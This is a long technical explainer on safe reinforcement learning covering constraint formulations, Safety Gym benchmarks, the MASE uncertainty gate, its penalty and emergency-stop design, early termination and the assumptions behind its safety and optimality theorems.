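# Uncertainty gates, Lagrangian methods and runtime shields in safe reinforcement learning

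## What does it mean for an agent to be safe while it is still learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep some measure of harm within bounds. The usual applications are robotics, autonomous driving and healthcare. Researchers disagree about what the bounds should apply to and whether they must hold from the start of training or only at the end.

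An agent's state is its situation at a given moment. For a wheeled robot, the state might include its position, speed and sensor readings. At each time step the agent picks an action, the state changes (partly by chance), and the agent receives a reward, a number that is higher when the task is going well. The policy is the rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state. Training runs in episodes, which are attempts of limited length, and the robot returns to a starting state after each one. This set-up is called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

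An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, or unconstrained learner, searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Two common examples are TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) and PPO (proximal policy optimisation). Both run the current policy for a batch of episodes, estimate which actions led to more reward than usual, and shift the policy towards those actions. To keep each shift small, TRPO limits how far the policy may move in one update, while PPO clips its objective so that a large move brings no extra gain. Neither algorithm accounts for danger separately from reward, so if breaking a vase does not lower the reward, the agent has no reason to avoid it.

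### Safe afterwards, or safe throughout

*Safety Gym* (OpenAI, 2019) describes a factory robot arm that learns to assemble widgets. Early in training, the arm may move at random because it hasn't yet learned what to do, and it could hit anyone standing nearby. Suppose that after some weeks it has a policy that never touches a person. The arm is now safe, but it was not safe during training, and the final policy does not help anyone it struck in the first week.

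Unsafe behaviour during learning matters little in a simulator, which is why most training happens there. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected this to change because human behaviour and other complex systems are hard to simulate well enough. Outside a simulator, a fence is a cheap way to keep people away from a robot arm while it learns, but it wouldn't work for a delivery robot on a pavement.

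Some loss of reward during learning is unavoidable, since an agent that already knew the best policy would have nothing to learn. The name for this loss is regret. If $\pi_n$ is the policy in episode $n$, $\pi^*$ the best safe policy, and $J_r$ the expected total reward, the regret over $N$ episodes is

$$R(N)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_n)\big).$$

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) also requires every $\pi_n$ in this sum to satisfy the safety constraint. The agent may perform poorly while it learns, as long as it stays safe.

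### Why cost is separate from reward

One way to make an agent careful is to subtract a penalty from its reward whenever it does something dangerous. In OpenAI's example, a self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is too low, the agent earns more by driving recklessly, and if it is too high, the agent may keep the car parked and learn nothing. Nobody can work out the right fine in advance from a limit such as "at most one collision in so many trips". Ray and colleagues also point out that even a fine that eventually produces a careful driver does not keep the car within that limit during training.

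The standard alternative is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. In a CMDP, every step has a cost as well as a reward, and the cost measures how unsafe the step was. The designer sets a budget for the cost, and the agent maximises reward while staying within it. In the car example, the designer picks the acceptable collision rate and leaves the trade-off to the algorithm.

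Someone still has to write the cost function, and a policy can satisfy a badly written one and still be unsafe. Ray and colleagues accept this objection, but argue that methods for learning a reward from human judgements can also learn a cost, and that a cost such as "do not strike a person" should carry over between tasks more easily than a reward for assembling widgets. Their experiments do not test this conjecture.

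### What the constraint bounds

"Stay within the budget" can mean several things. Write $c(s_h,a_h)\ge 0$ for the cost of taking action $a_h$ in state $s_h$ at step $h$, $H$ for the number of steps in an episode, and $d$ for the budget. The most common constraint is on the expected total cost:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c(s_h,a_h)\Big]\le d.$$

The expectation is an average over all the episodes that policy $\pi$ could produce. A stricter constraint drops the average and requires the total to stay within the budget in every episode, or strictly speaking with probability one:

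$$\Pr{}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c(s_h,a_h)\le d\Big]=1.$$

One can also limit each step by itself, with a threshold $b$ that no single step may exceed:

$$\Pr{}_\pi\big[c(s_h,a_h)\le b\big]=1\quad\text{for every } h.$$

The last kind caps the probability of ever failing. With $S_{\text{unsafe}}$ for the set of states the agent should stay out of, and $p$ for the cap,

$$\Pr{}_\pi\big[s_h\in S_{\text{unsafe}}\text{ for some }h\le H\big]\le p.$$

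Robot engineers often think of safety in this last form, for instance when they want the chance of a collision during a flight to be below one per cent.

An example shows how much these differ. Two robots cross a room with a dangerous patch of floor. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, each step on the patch costs 1, other steps cost nothing, and the budget is 25. Robot A avoids the patch in nine episodes out of ten and gets stuck on it for 200 steps in the tenth. Robot B takes a shortcut over the patch in every episode and spends exactly 20 steps on it. Both robots have an expected cost of 20 per episode.

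| Constraint | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost at most 25 | met (20) | met (20) |
| Total cost at most 25 in every episode | broken (200 in one episode out of ten) | met (always 20) |
| No step with any cost | broken | broken |
| Probability of ever touching the patch at most 0.15 | met (0.1) | broken (1) |

Robot A satisfies the usual CMDP constraint but still exceeds the budget by a factor of eight in a tenth of its episodes. Robot B never exceeds the budget, yet it violates the probability cap every time. So the list is not simply ordered from lenient to strict.

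The chance of ever touching the patch is never larger than the expected number of steps spent on it, so an expected-cost budget of 0.1 guarantees a failure probability of at most 0.1. A budget of 25 gives no useful bound, because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a suitable cost can imply a probability constraint, but the two are not equivalent.

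Which one is appropriate depends on the harm. If the harm is wear on a gripper, limiting the average is enough. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of planetary rovers, where a good average is worth little because a single violation may end the mission. A stricter constraint leaves the agent fewer policies to choose from, so it will usually collect less reward.

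### The same constraints during training

Any of these definitions becomes a requirement on training when it applies to every policy the agent runs while learning. For expected cost, this means $J_c(\pi_n)\le d$ for every episode $n$, where $J_c$ is the expected total cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this definition and includes a theorem that it holds for all episodes at once with probability at least $1-2\delta$, for a small $\delta$ that the designer picks. The $2\delta$ bounds the probability that learning goes wrong because of unlucky data or an unlucky choice of models. Otherwise, the theorem still limits only the average cost over possible episodes. An agent that behaved like Robot A for 1,000 training episodes would meet this requirement even though about 100 episodes would go far over budget.

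The choice of what to bound is therefore separate from the choice of when to bound it, as *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) also stresses, but in practice the two have tended to go together. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) tabulates which published algorithms come with a proof of safety during training. One of the 17 works it lists on online learning under an expected-cost budget has such a proof, compared with nine of the ten on limits that must hold at every step with probability one.

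During learning, a limit on the cost of each step is easier to enforce than a limit on the total cost of an episode. An agent that can estimate the cost of its next step can check it against the limit before acting, but the total also depends on everything the policy will do afterwards, in an environment the agent does not yet know. Wendl and colleagues nevertheless prove that their method keeps expected cost within budget in every training episode with high probability, given a cautious starting policy and some regularity in the environment.

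### A limit for every step

Wachi and colleagues took the step-by-step form and made it more general. Their generalised safe exploration problem is to maximise reward subject to

$$\Pr{}_\pi\big[c(s_h,a_h)\le b_h\big]=1\quad\text{for every } h,$$

where the limit $b_h$ may now change from step to step. The agent learns $b_h$ when it reaches step $h$ and not before. A car on a road with changing speed limits is in this position, and so is a robot among moving obstacles. The constraint has to hold in training as well as afterwards, without a single violation.

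A moving limit also makes it possible to express a budget for the whole episode. Give the agent the full budget at the first step, and after each step subtract what it has just spent:

$$b_1=d,\qquad b_{h+1}=b_h-c(s_h,a_h).$$

The limit at each step is then the budget that remains. If no step costs more than this, the total stays within $d$. Conversely, if any step costs more, the total ends above $d$, because later costs are never negative and so cannot bring it back down. The step limits therefore allow exactly the same behaviour as the limit on the total, and they do nothing to slow the agent's use of the budget before it runs out. On Robot A's bad day, the limit would fall from 25 to 0 over the first 25 steps on the patch. It would have no effect during those steps, since no step costs more than 1, but a 26th step on the patch would break the constraint.

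Many papers discount later costs by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that the constrained total is $\sum_h \gamma^{h-1}c(s_h,a_h)$. The recursion becomes

$$b_{h+1}=\frac{b_h-c(s_h,a_h)}{\gamma}.$$

With discounting, the remaining budget grows whenever the agent incurs no cost. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$, the budget is 20 and the cost is at most 1 per step. After 161 steps without any cost, the remaining budget exceeds 100. The agent can then incur the full cost at every later step and never run out, because the budget's growth of about 1% per step exceeds the cost. A discounted budget is therefore a weak safeguard in long episodes, whatever the probability with which it must hold.

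The generalised problem has no solution without further assumptions. If the limit is 0.1 and every available action costs 0.5, the agent has no safe action and should never have entered that state. Wachi and colleagues address this by assuming an emergency stop that always works. The agent also does not know the cost function in advance, so it can judge an untried action only if similar actions have similar costs. Here they assume that the agent can put a reliable margin of error around its cost estimates.

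### Three approaches, often to different problems

Wachi and colleagues state that the generalised problem does not cover expected-cost constraints. The remaining-budget recursion cannot bring them in because it acts on the current episode, so it would stop Robot A after 25 steps on the patch even though Robot A's average cost is within the limit. The survey by Wachi and colleagues splits an expected budget into step limits, but these limit the average cost of step $h$ across all possible episodes, which an agent cannot check in the middle of one episode. The 2023 paper includes a limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states among the problems it covers, whereas the survey a year later treats the same limit as a special case of expected cost. The survey's classification is more natural because the formula contains an expectation over episodes.

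The three approaches often address different safety problems, which matters when comparing them. An uncertainty gate lets an unconstrained learner act only if the estimated cost of the action, plus a margin for uncertainty, is within the limit. Wachi and colleagues' version addresses the generalised problem. Lagrangian methods penalise cost with a weight that rises while the agent is over the limit and falls otherwise, and most of them aim to limit expected cost. A runtime shield blocks or replaces actions that a model of the dangers marks as too risky, and typically enforces a rule about which states to avoid or a cap on the probability of reaching them. If a gate collects less reward than a Lagrangian method on the same task, part of the difference may be due to the gate solving a harder problem.

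### Safety Gym

Much of the experimental evidence comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that Ray and colleagues introduced. In each task, a robot in a cluttered space has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target. The robot can be Point, which moves on a plane and has one control for turning and one for driving; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; or Doggo, which has four legs and is much harder to control. The clutter includes hazards (circles on the ground that the robot can enter but should not), fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. Each step has a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise.

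Each combination of robot and task has three levels. Level 0 has no constraints and is used for debugging, which leaves 18 constrained tasks at levels 1 and 2. PointGoal1, for example, is the Point robot on the goal task at level 1. Its arena has eight hazards, according to *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026). The robot earns reward for getting closer to the goal and a bonus for reaching it. The goal then moves to a new place, while the rest of the layout stays the same. TRPO and PPO, trained on reward alone, score well on these tasks by driving through the hazards.

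In the original experiments, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the budget for its expected total cost is 25. Ray and colleagues also report the cost rate, which is the total cost of a training run divided by its number of steps. A rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode just met the budget. The rate is a fair summary of how much harm a run did, but, as they concede, a run whose cost swings widely can have the same rate as a steady one.

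The layout in the original tasks changes at random at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route. Wachi and colleagues used PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 with a budget of 20 that applied to every episode, and they fixed the positions of the obstacles to guarantee that a safe solution existed. Fixed obstacles make it easier to learn where the danger is, but the constraint is much stricter. Scores from the two set-ups are therefore not comparable, even when the tasks have the same name.

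## How does an uncertainty gate decide when the learner may act?

An uncertainty gate checks each action before the agent takes it, and allows it only if the data so far rule out a cost above the limit. Wachi and colleagues built such a gate for their generalised problem and named it MASE, for Meta-Algorithm for Safe Exploration. It is a meta-algorithm because it specifies how to combine a statistical model that estimates costs with a reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises reward, but leaves the choice of both open.

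### Checking a single action

For every state $s$ and action $a$, the statistical model supplies an estimate $\mu(s,a)$ of the cost and an uncertainty bound $\Gamma(s,a)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true cost is within the bound for all states and actions at once:

$$|c(s,a)-\mu(s,a)|\le\Gamma(s,a).$$

So the highest cost that the data leave open is $\mu+\Gamma$. MASE permits an action at step $h$ if this worst case is within the current limit $b_h$. Costs run from 0 to 1, so a worst case above 1 counts as 1. The permitted set is

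$$\mathcal{A}_h^+=\{a : \min\{1,\ \mu(s_h,a)+\Gamma(s_h,a)\}\le b_h\}.$$

For example, a rover on rough ground can go left, straight on or right. The cost of each move is the rover's tilt as a fraction of the angle at which it would tip over, and the limit is 0.5.

| Action | Estimated cost | Uncertainty bound | Worst case | At a limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | permitted |
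| Straight on | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 | blocked |
| Right | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 | blocked |

The gate blocks the path to the right, even though that path has the lowest estimated tilt, because the rover has hardly any data about it and a tilt of 0.65 is still possible. An agent that used only the estimates would go right and might well stay within the limit, but the limit has to hold every time.

A gate can also set separate thresholds for risk and uncertainty instead of adding the bound to the estimate. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) does this for robot arms and overrides an action that reaches either threshold. With thresholds of 0.5 for the estimate and 0.3 for the bound, the rover could go straight on, which MASE forbids, but it could not take an action with an estimate of 0.05 and a bound of 0.40, which MASE would permit. The sum in MASE can be read directly as a ceiling on the cost, whereas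 Shithil and Liu have to calibrate their two thresholds on held-out data and offer no formal guarantee of zero violations. However, their risk estimate covers violations later in the episode as well as at the next step.

### One episode under the gate

With the permitted set defined, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. The learner chooses an action from the permitted set, and the agent carries it out.
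2. The agent observes the reward, the cost and the next state.
3. It works out the limit for the next step.
4. It forms the permitted set for the state it has just reached.
5. If that set contains at least one action, the agent stores the step in its data with the ordinary reward and goes back to the top of the list.
6. If the set is empty, the agent stores the step with a penalty in place of the reward. It then triggers the emergency stop, which ends the episode and returns it to the starting state.
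7. After the episode, the learner trains on the stored data. The model uses the new cost measurements to update its estimates and bounds, and MASE recalculates the stored penalties.

The emergency stop comes before the agent acts in the new state, so if the bounds are correct, the agent stops without having broken the limit.

The gate checks whether the next action is safe, but not where it leads. The rover may take the permitted path to the left and arrive on a ledge where every further move could tilt it too far, leaving the emergency stop as the only way out. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) puts an earlier gate, GoOSE, around existing unsafe algorithms. GoOSE would keep the rover off the ledge because it excludes any decision from which there is no known safe way back. But it requires advance knowledge of which states lead to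 which, and MASE does not. MASE relies on the emergency stop if the rover reaches the ledge, and on the penalty to keep it away in later episodes.

These steps fail if the model is so uncertain that it blocks every action in the starting state. An emergency stop doesn't help, because it returns the agent to the same state with no new data. The model therefore needs enough prior knowledge to permit at least one action there. Turchetta and colleagues explicitly assume this by starting their algorithm with a small set of decisions already known to be safe.

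### How a blocked action becomes available

While the gate blocks the path to the right, the rover can learn about that path only from other measurements. Driving the path to the left many times may help, depending on how the model relates the two paths.

For complex tasks, Wachi and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs have correlated costs. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the model's errors on the left and right paths, and $\sigma_L$ and $\sigma_R$ the typical sizes (standard deviations) of those errors. After $n$ measurements on the left, each with noise variance $\omega^2$, the typical error on the right falls to

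$$\sigma_R'=\sigma_R\sqrt{1-\rho^2\,\frac{n\sigma_L^2}{n\sigma_L^2+\omega^2}}.$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $\sigma_R\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The uncertainty bound is a multiple of the typical error, so it shrinks by the same factor if the multiple stays fixed.

With no correlation, the bound on the right stays at 0.60 however often the rover goes left. With a correlation of 0.5, the bound can fall to 0.52, but the worst case is then 0.57 and the gate still blocks the path. With a correlation of 0.8, the bound can fall to 0.36, which lowers the worst case to 0.41, and the rover may go right. If the estimate stays at 0.05, the correlation must be at least 0.66 for data from the left to be enough to let the rover go right.

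But the estimate for the right may not stay at 0.05. Suppose the tilt on the left turns out to be 0.32 instead of 0.30. With a correlation of 0.8, the estimate for the right rises by almost 0.10, because its error is six times as large as the error on the left. The worst case is then 0.506, so the path stays blocked.

The path can also become allowed in other ways. The rover may meet similar ground elsewhere, or it may reach the same place when the limit is 0.7, which lets it go right and measure the tilt directly. All but the last of these ways depend on similar actions having similar costs.

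In MASE, the learner chooses actions for their expected reward and finds out whether blocked actions are safe only as a by-product. A good path can therefore stay blocked throughout training if expected reward never leads the rover to collect the relevant data. Wachi and colleagues reduce this problem in a more theoretical version of MASE, where the learner favours actions with uncertain rewards, and uncertainty about reward and cost shrinks together.

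When the algorithm inside GoOSE suggests a decision of unknown safety, GoOSE tries safe decisions that would provide information about the suggestion. It continues until it can either establish that the suggestion is safe or conclude that no practical level of precision would establish this, in which case it removes the option. These tests may yield little reward themselves, but they help determine whether the learner can make the decision its algorithm suggested.

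### The penalty for getting stuck

The learner has to find out that the ledge is a bad place to go. MASE does this by changing the reward:

$$\hat r(s_h,a_h)=\begin{cases}-\dfrac{\kappa}{\min_a\Gamma(s_{h+1},a)} & \text{if } \mathcal{A}_{h+1}^+ \text{ is empty,}\\[2ex] r(s_h,a_h) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The penalty applies to the step that brought the agent into the state with no permitted action, because that step was the avoidable mistake. The penalty gets larger in magnitude as the smallest uncertainty bound in that state shrinks. For $\kappa=1$, a smallest bound of 0.5 gives a penalty of −2, and 0.05 gives −20.

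The penalty grows with certainty because an empty permitted set is a more reliable sign of danger later in training. Early on, the bounds are wide, and the gate stops the rover in many places where some action is safe but there is too little data to establish that. A heavy penalty would teach the learner to avoid such a place, perhaps for good, since it would collect no data there to correct the mistake. Later the bounds are narrow, and an empty set is good evidence that every action would break the limit. If all costs were known exactly, the penalty would be infinite, which Wachi and colleagues consider reasonable because the step would be certain to end in a violation or a stop.

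However, the smallest bound is a rough measure of certainty. Suppose the rover reaches a state with two actions and a limit of 0.5. One action leads over a familiar edge, with an estimate of 0.90 and a bound of 0.02. The other leads onto unexplored ground, with an estimate of 0.05 and a bound of 0.60. The gate blocks both. Whether the rover needed to stop depends on the unexplored ground, about which it has almost no data, yet the formula gives a penalty of −50 because it uses the familiar edge's smaller bound. Dividing by the largest bound would give about −1.7, which fits the reasoning behind the formula better.

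The penalty also has to be large compared with the available rewards. When an emergency stop ends an episode, the agent loses whatever it would have earned in the rest of it. Near the end of an episode this is very little, so if the penalty is small, the learner may learn to take a quick gain even when doing so triggers a stop. Wachi and colleagues list the penalty for their Safety Gym runs as −1, which could mean a constant penalty or a $\kappa$ of 1.

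### Why old penalties need rewriting

Many learners train on old data as well as new, drawing past steps from a replay buffer at each update. A penalty in the buffer reflects the model's training up to the point when the agent stored that penalty.

MASE applies the reward formula again to the stored steps whenever the model changes, because the old rewards may no longer be right. For example, the rover might step onto a ledge in episode 5, find no permitted action, and store a penalty of −2. By episode 200, the smallest bound on that ledge might have fallen from 0.5 to 0.05. If the gate would still block every action there, the penalty should now be −20, and training on the old figure would make the learner too willing to step onto the ledge. If an action has since become permitted, the rover would no longer have to stop, so the step should get its ordinary reward, and training on the old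 penalty would make the learner too reluctant to take it.

To do this, an implementation has to store the original reward, in case the penalty has to be removed, and the limit that applied in the next state, because the permitted set depends on that limit. Wachi and colleagues' pseudo-code stores only the state, the action, the modified reward and the next state.

Rewriting outdated penalties is essential for algorithms such as TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), which reuse old steps many times. It matters less for standard TRPO, which Wachi and colleagues used in Safety Gym, because TRPO learns from a batch of recent episodes and then discards it, so outdated penalties soon disappear.

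### What the gate does under an episode budget

So far the limit has applied to each step. When the constraint is a budget for the whole episode, the limit $b_h$ is the remaining budget, and the gate behaves differently.

No step costs more than 1, so $\min\{1,\mu+\Gamma\}$ is never above 1. If the remaining budget is 1 or more, every action satisfies

$$\min\{1,\mu(s_h,a)+\Gamma(s_h,a)\}\le 1\le b_h,$$

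and the permitted set contains all actions, however dangerous they are. The gate blocks nothing until the remaining budget falls below 1. With a budget of 20, the robot can drive straight through a hazard, with the gate in full working order, and incur 19 units of cost before the gate can have any effect.

In Safety Gym, each step has a cost of 0 or 1. Without discounting, the remaining budget therefore falls by one with each unsafe step, from 20 to 0. The gate permits every action while the budget is at least 1. At 0, it permits an action only if the action's estimate and bound add up to no more than zero, which rarely happens while the model has any uncertainty left. So the agent stops after its twentieth unsafe step, as it would with a simple counter and no estimate of cost or uncertainty.

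Wachi and colleagues discount costs by a factor of 0.99, which makes the gate slightly less strict. Starting with a budget of 20, a robot that stays inside a hazard can take 22 unsafe steps in a row, after which about 0.20 of its budget remains. The model's predictions now matter, because the robot may continue only with actions whose worst-case cost is at most 0.20. If it finds such actions and they cost nothing, discounting raises the remaining budget above 1 after roughly 160 steps, and the gate permits every action again.

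When Wachi and colleagues report that MASE violated no safety constraint in Safety Gym, they mean that it stayed within the budget in every episode. Even if costs are not discounted, an agent that spent 20 steps in hazards in each of 500 episodes would take 10,000 unsafe steps without violating the constraint.

Wendl and colleagues use a gate that looks further ahead. It adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking the learner's next action and then following a cautious backup policy for the rest of the episode. Suppose the robot has used 12 units of its 20-unit budget, and the forecast is 9. Ignoring discounting, the total of 21 is over the budget, so the backup policy takes over at once. MASE would block nothing at this point, because 8 units remain. It can wait because it assumes that an emergency stop is always possible and incurs no cost, an assumption that Wendl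 and colleagues call restrictive.

### In what sense the learner is unconstrained

The learner in MASE works on a surrogate problem with the same states as the original task, the modified reward $\hat r$, the emergency stop as an extra action, and no cost function. Its objective is to maximise $\hat r$, with no budget or weighted cost term, so an ordinary algorithm such as TRPO or TD3 can train it without changes to the update rule.

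The safety argument only works if every action the learner takes comes from the permitted set, so something has to enforce this. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) distinguish three ways to do so. Masking offers the learner only safe actions. Replacement lets the learner propose any action and swaps an unsafe proposal for a safe action, which may be random or come from a fail-safe controller. Projection swaps an unsafe proposal for the closest safe action. The pseudo-code of MASE only requires the action to be in the set, but Wachi and colleagues compare their method to a form of shielding that removes unsafe actions before the learner chooses, which amounts to masking.

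Masking is easy for the rover with its three paths. The gate sets the probability of going straight on or right to zero, so the rover goes left. In Safety Gym, an action consists of continuous control values, and the permitted set can have any shape. The agent would have to search the whole range of actions to conclude that the set is empty. If the search overlooks a permitted action, the agent may stop unnecessarily, which is safe but wastes the episode. This problem seldom arises under an episode budget, because every action is permitted for most of the episode.

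When the gate replaces or projects the learner's proposed action, the stored data should record the action that the agent carried out. If the learner proposes going right and the gate makes the rover go left, the reward that follows comes from going left. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore advises training the critic, the part of the learner that estimates how good an action is, on the action carried out. Otherwise the learner would credit going right with the results of going left.

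Confining the learner does not necessarily make the final policy worse. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a learner trained behind a filter converges to the best safe policy if the filter prevents every violation and is otherwise as permissive as possible. The gate in MASE does not meet that condition early on, when it also blocks safe actions. The gate also keeps changing, so the surrogate problem after episode 200 differs from the one after episode 5, whereas the usual convergence proofs assume a fixed problem.

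Under an episode budget, the learner also needs the remaining budget as an input. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) showed how to include this number in the state, and Wachi and colleagues took the formula for their moving limit from that paper. Suppose a robot is in front of a narrow hazard with the goal behind it. It should probably drive across if 15 units are left, but it should go around if only half a unit is left. If the learner's only input were the robot's position, the same action in the same place would sometimes earn a reward and sometimes a penalty, and the learner could not distinguish the two situations. Sauté RL gives the learner a large penalty once the remaining budget is negative, but no gate prevents it from exceeding the budget during training.

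### Stopping before a violation or after it

Reinforcement learning episodes are often ended early. Simulated walking robots, for example, usually start again as soon as they fall over, because lying on the ground teaches them little about walking. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, apply early termination to constrained problems. The agent keeps a running total of its costs, and as soon as the total exceeds the budget, the episode ends with a fixed termination reward $r_e$, which is normally negative. The new problem has no constraint, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can work on it. Sun and colleagues prove that, in environments without randomness, the best policy is the same as in the original problem if $r_e$ is low enough.

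Their main motive was to learn faster. A good policy never goes over the budget, so the agent has no need to learn what to do afterwards. In the simplest case, where the unsafe states are ones the agent could never leave anyway, they show that the worst-case regret without early termination is larger by a factor of at least

$$\frac{|S|}{|S|-|S_{\text{unsafe}}|+1},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|S_{\text{unsafe}}|$ the number of unsafe ones. With 100 states, 40 of them unsafe, the factor is about 1.6.

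Under early termination, an agent that keeps returning to the start sees little of the environment beyond it, a problem that Sun and colleagues call limited state visitation. They address it by giving the learner a summary of its last few steps, computed by a recurrent neural network, which helped the learner cope with unfamiliar states. MASE shares this problem, and Wachi and colleagues blame emergency stops for some of the reward it loses.

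In most of their experiments, Sun and colleagues used a stricter version that sets the budget to zero and ends the episode at the first cost. On a Safety Gym task with the Car robot, this version gave lower cost and higher reward than tracking the budget. The stricter version can also fail completely, as they show with a robot that starts inside a ring of hazards and has a budget of 1. The robot could cross the ring once and stay within its budget, but the stricter rule ends the episode before the robot gets outside.

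The two methods penalise the agent differently because they stop for different reasons. An early-terminated problem stops after a violation has happened, so a fixed penalty is enough. MASE stops because a violation might follow, so its penalty depends on how certain the model is. Choosing the fixed penalty is still a matter of judgement. Sun and colleagues used −10 in their mazes and −1 elsewhere, and found that harsher penalties made the agent more cautious, which lowered both cost and reward.

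Wachi and colleagues present stopping beforehand as the main advantage of MASE over early termination. In their Safety Gym comparison, the early-terminated agent broke the constraint in most episodes and MASE in none. With a budget of 20 and costs of 0 or 1, however, the two methods can differ by as little as one step. Without discounting, MASE stops after the twentieth unsafe step and the early-terminated agent after the twenty-first. Lowering the early-terminated agent's budget to 19 would make it stop after the twentieth as well, so its total cost would never exceed 20. Lowering any budget by the highest possible cost of one step has the same effect, and requires a reliable way to stop but no uncertainty bound. Under a budget, the gate's added benefit is that the agent can continue through the last unit when the model predicts with low uncertainty that the next steps will have low costs.

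The advantage is much greater when the limit applies to each step. If a rover must never tilt beyond 0.5, there is no running total to monitor, and ending the episode after the first excessive tilt is too late if the rover has already rolled over. Only estimating the tilt before each move, with a margin for error, can keep the rover on the path to the left.

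## What does the gate guarantee during training, and when can its uncertainty bound be trusted?

The gate can guarantee the rover's safety only if the margin it adds to each estimate covers the true tilt. Otherwise, it may permit a move that tips the rover over. Wachi and colleagues assume the margin is correct and prove two theorems about MASE. The safety theorem takes only a few lines to prove. The optimality theorem gives conditions under which the learner can still find the best safe policy, but these conditions are much harder to meet.

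### From a correct bound to a safe training run

The safety theorem assumes that the uncertainty bound is correct for all states and actions at once with probability at least $1-\delta$, and that the emergency stop works in every state at no cost. With the same probability, the agent then never breaks a limit:

1. Take the case in which the bound is correct for all states and actions. This case has probability at least $1-\delta$.
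2. If the permitted set contains an action, the agent takes one from it. The cost of that action is at most 1 and at most $\mu+\Gamma$, so $c(s_h,a_h)\le\min\{1,\mu(s_h,a_h)+\Gamma(s_h,a_h)\}\le b_h$.
3. If the permitted set is empty, the agent stops before it incurs any further cost.
4. So no step breaks its limit in this case. A violation requires the bound to be wrong somewhere, which has probability at most $\delta$.

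The theorem holds however the learner chooses among the permitted actions, even if the learner is untrained. It also holds for a gate whose bounds are so wide that it stops every episode early and the agent earns no reward.

The bound has to be correct for all actions at once because the gate selects among them. Suppose instead that each individual bound is correct 99% of the time, and that 900 of 1,000 possible actions would break the limit. The gate wrongly permits about 1% of those 900, or 9 actions. If the model has enough data for the gate to permit 20 of the 100 safe actions, then 9 of the 29 permitted actions are dangerous, even though 99% of the bounds are correct.

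The model also changes after every episode, and each new version has to be right. If each version had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong version in 500 episodes would be over 99%. The theorem therefore needs a statistical result that covers the whole training run with a single $\delta$, and such results exist for some models.

Safety during training depends as much on the emergency stop as on the uncertainty bound. Wachi and colleagues counted 154 emergency stops in 500 episodes of the PointGoal1 experiment. If a stop failed 1% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in 154 stops would be 79%, however good the uncertainty bound was.

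Finally, the theorem treats cost as a fixed function of state and action. If gusts of wind make the same move tilt the rover by different amounts, a bound on the average tilt doesn't guarantee that every move stays within the limit. For example, an average tilt of 0.45 is within a limit of 0.5, but a gust that adds 0.1 would raise it to 0.55.

### When the best policy gets through the gate

A safe gate might still block the policy that the designer wants. The optimality theorem rules this out if the best safe policy has some room to spare. The assumption is that this policy always stays at least a safety margin $\zeta$ below the limit:

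$$c(s_h,\pi^*(s_h))\le b_h-\zeta\quad\text{for every } h.$$

The theorem also requires $\Gamma(s,a)\le\zeta/2$ for all states and actions. The estimate can be too high by $\Gamma$, and the gate then adds another $\Gamma$, so for every action of the best policy

$$\mu+\Gamma\le c+2\Gamma\le c+\zeta\le b_h.$$

The gate therefore permits all of them. For example, the limit might be 0.5, the margin 0.2 and a path's true tilt 0.3. With a bound of 0.1, the estimate is at most 0.4 and the worst case at most 0.5, so the rover may take the path.

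The learner must also prefer this policy to one that collects reward and then runs into an emergency stop. This is the job of the penalty $\kappa/\min_a\Gamma$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor $\gamma$, the most an agent can earn in $H$ steps is $V_{\max}=(1-\gamma^H)/(1-\gamma)$. The theorem requires

$$\kappa>\frac{\zeta\,V_{\max}}{2\gamma^H}.$$

Since the smallest bound is at most $\zeta/2$, the penalty then exceeds $V_{\max}/\gamma^H$. Dividing by $\gamma^H$ accounts for discounting, which shrinks the penalty most when the stop comes at the very end of the episode. An episode that ends in a stop therefore has a negative discounted return, which is worse than doing nothing.

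For $\zeta=0.2$, $\gamma=0.99$ and 100 steps, $V_{\max}$ is 63.4 and $\gamma^H$ is 0.366, so $\kappa$ must exceed about 17.3 and the penalty is at least about 173. For 1,000-step episodes, the usual length in Safety Gym, the same formula gives a penalty of more than 2 million.

If the penalty of −1 that Wachi and colleagues list for Safety Gym is a constant, it is far too small for the theorem to apply, even at 100 steps. If it means $\kappa=1$, the theorem applies at 100 steps only when $\zeta$ is below 0.0115, with all uncertainty bounds below 0.006. The formula is deliberately cautious, and a Safety Gym robot earns much less than 1 on most steps, so a smaller penalty than the formula requires may work in practice, although the theorem does not show that it will.

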